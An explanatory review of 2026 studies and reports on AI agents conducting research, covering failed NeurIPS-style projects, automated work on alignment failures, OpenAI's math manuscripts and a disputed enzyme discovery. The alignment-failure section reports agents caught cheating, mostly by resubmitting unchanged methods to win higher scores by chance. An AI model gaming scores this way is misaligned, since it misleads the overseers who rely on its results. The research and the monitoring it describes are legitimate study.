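By 2026, agents could carry out research projects as well as propose them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up their findings. The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

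One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables no longer resembles its earlier data. For each question, the agent had $3,000 of credit for running the model, processors for experiments and, after an extension, six days.

| | Personas | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
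| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |

The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments, repairing faulty computing environments and reviewing the literature with only minor logistical help. Their first hypotheses also resembled the human authors' early ideas.

The agents failed at deciding what to do next. The agent on the personas question planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, got poor results and dropped them. The agent on the tables question tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

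The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, and their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections that human experts later made, but mixed them with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such reviews could serve as a training signal, but point out that a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good on these two papers.

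The agents didn't disguise their failures. The researchers found no sign that the agents misrepresented data, and the agents abandoned marketable claims when the evidence contradicted those claims. So these papers were not the convincing errors that pessimists fear, at least to reviewers who had spent months on the same questions. It is less clear how a hurried reviewer would have judged them.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a small sample. But when the team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same problems appeared.

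Also in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported much better results with the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Their agents tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent would propose a training method, write it up, train the small model for about 30 minutes and receive a score. Agents could also read each other's results.

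The researchers measured each kind of misbehaviour with three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated what share of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score a method had closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is based on their product, so a method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by exploiting a single test. The researchers also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

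The best method for each of the ten problems closed between 26 per cent (sycophancy) and 96 per cent (reward hacking) of the gap. All ten methods also improved results on another benchmark that the agents never saw. For seven of the problems, the researchers collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research, who had up to eight hours each. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average.

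Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct contest, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of its lead may be luck. If 150 methods all truly closed 50 per cent of the gap, and the measurements were typically off by three points, the highest score would be about 58 per cent.

Few of the methods were new. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the proposals followed an approach from 2023. When the researchers accepted only ideas that an AI judge considered novel, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the human ideas. In open-ended conversations, however, that method controlled sycophancy less well than the winner found without the novelty requirement. For power seeking, a similarly novel method did much better than the one found without the requirement.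 The agents can therefore find less obvious methods that work, but the AI judge's novelty score doesn't predict which ones will.

People also supplied the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise, and that agents have no target when a type of misbehaviour has no benchmark yet. A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

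Because both teams used Opus 4.8, its training can't explain why the agents did well in one study and badly in the other. The software, the standards for success and the feedback available during the work all differed. Chen's agents got a number after every attempt, so they could tell when to abandon an idea, while Kirgis's agents had to decide that for themselves. The weights stayed the same in both studies, so neither shows what human feedback taught the model.

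### Hundreds of mathematical results

A mathematical proof can be better evidence of insight than a benchmark score, because it can settle a question that nobody had answered. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known open problem in theoretical computer science. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough.

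Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results in the mathematics manuscripts OpenAI published came with a formal proof in Lean. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and said that results without formal proofs might contain errors.

Within a day of publishing 722 math papers, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which relays reporting by Retraction Watch. OpenAI also revised 14 other papers. It says it found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

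Three of the 722 papers (0.4 per cent) had been withdrawn, but people had hardly begun to read them, so the rate is a poor measure of how many are wrong. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the papers without Lean proofs.

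Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. Those failures matter for estimating how reliable the model is, but they don't weaken a correct proof. A proof that passes a sound check is valid however many attempts the model needed, whereas picking the best of 150 noisy benchmark scores inflates the result.

It is harder to establish who supplied the ideas, because OpenAI did not publish its prompts. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested the model had posed them itself. If so, the case for independent insight would be stronger, since choosing a good question is part of research judgement. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this.

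Earlier, in September, OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model worked for about 88 hours, followed by 17 hours of formalisation and verification. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) says that OpenAI denies this. A formal proof can't settle the dispute, because it would be just as valid if the key idea had come from someone else.

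Many of the October papers are also hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile said that others cite earlier work well.

Human graders would normally penalise unreadable proofs, so the poor writing fits a model trained mainly on machine checks. In Wen's experiment on misleading answers, the control model rewarded only for correctness also argued unconvincingly. But this account of the training is a guess, since OpenAI hasn't disclosed even its model's name, and there is no basis for crediting these results to human feedback.

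### Who had the idea about the enzymes?

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a discovery that Claude had made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which read RNA and make matching DNA. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes.

The scientists gave Claude five examples and asked it to search public databases for interesting new ones. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, they picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed these to the 20 most compelling. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic named the system ART.

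A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had studied the same system for four years without publishing its findings. He had shared drafts and data with Claude while using it for writing, coding and other tasks. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he says he is concerned that Anthropic used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on any user transcripts and knew of no earlier published work on the system.

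Anthropic acknowledges that other researchers had already identified the enzyme. It says Claude's contribution was to notice the repeats and an associated protein, but Mestre says his group had found these more than a year earlier. ART may therefore have been missing from the published literature but already known to some scientists. Nobody yet knows what ART does, so researchers can check whether the pattern exists but not whether it will be useful for editing genes.

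Claude could still have found the pattern independently, since it searched the raw sequences and two groups studying the same data can notice the same thing. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. A 2023 patent filing also covers several reverse transcriptases, including those Mestre had found, so a model might have learned from public documents, rather than private chats, that these enzymes were interesting without learning about the repeats.

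Anthropic could search the training data for Mestre's drafts and let outsiders inspect the agents' records. It could also give the same instructions to an older model, trained before Mestre shared his findings about the repeats. If that model also found the repeats, the case for independent discovery would be much stronger. Failing to find them would prove little, because the older model might be less capable.

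Neither test would show what role human feedback played. Scientists set the direction and ran the laboratory experiments, but Anthropic hasn't said which part of Claude's training taught it to notice an odd pattern. Claude could have learned this from biology papers before anyone graded its answers.
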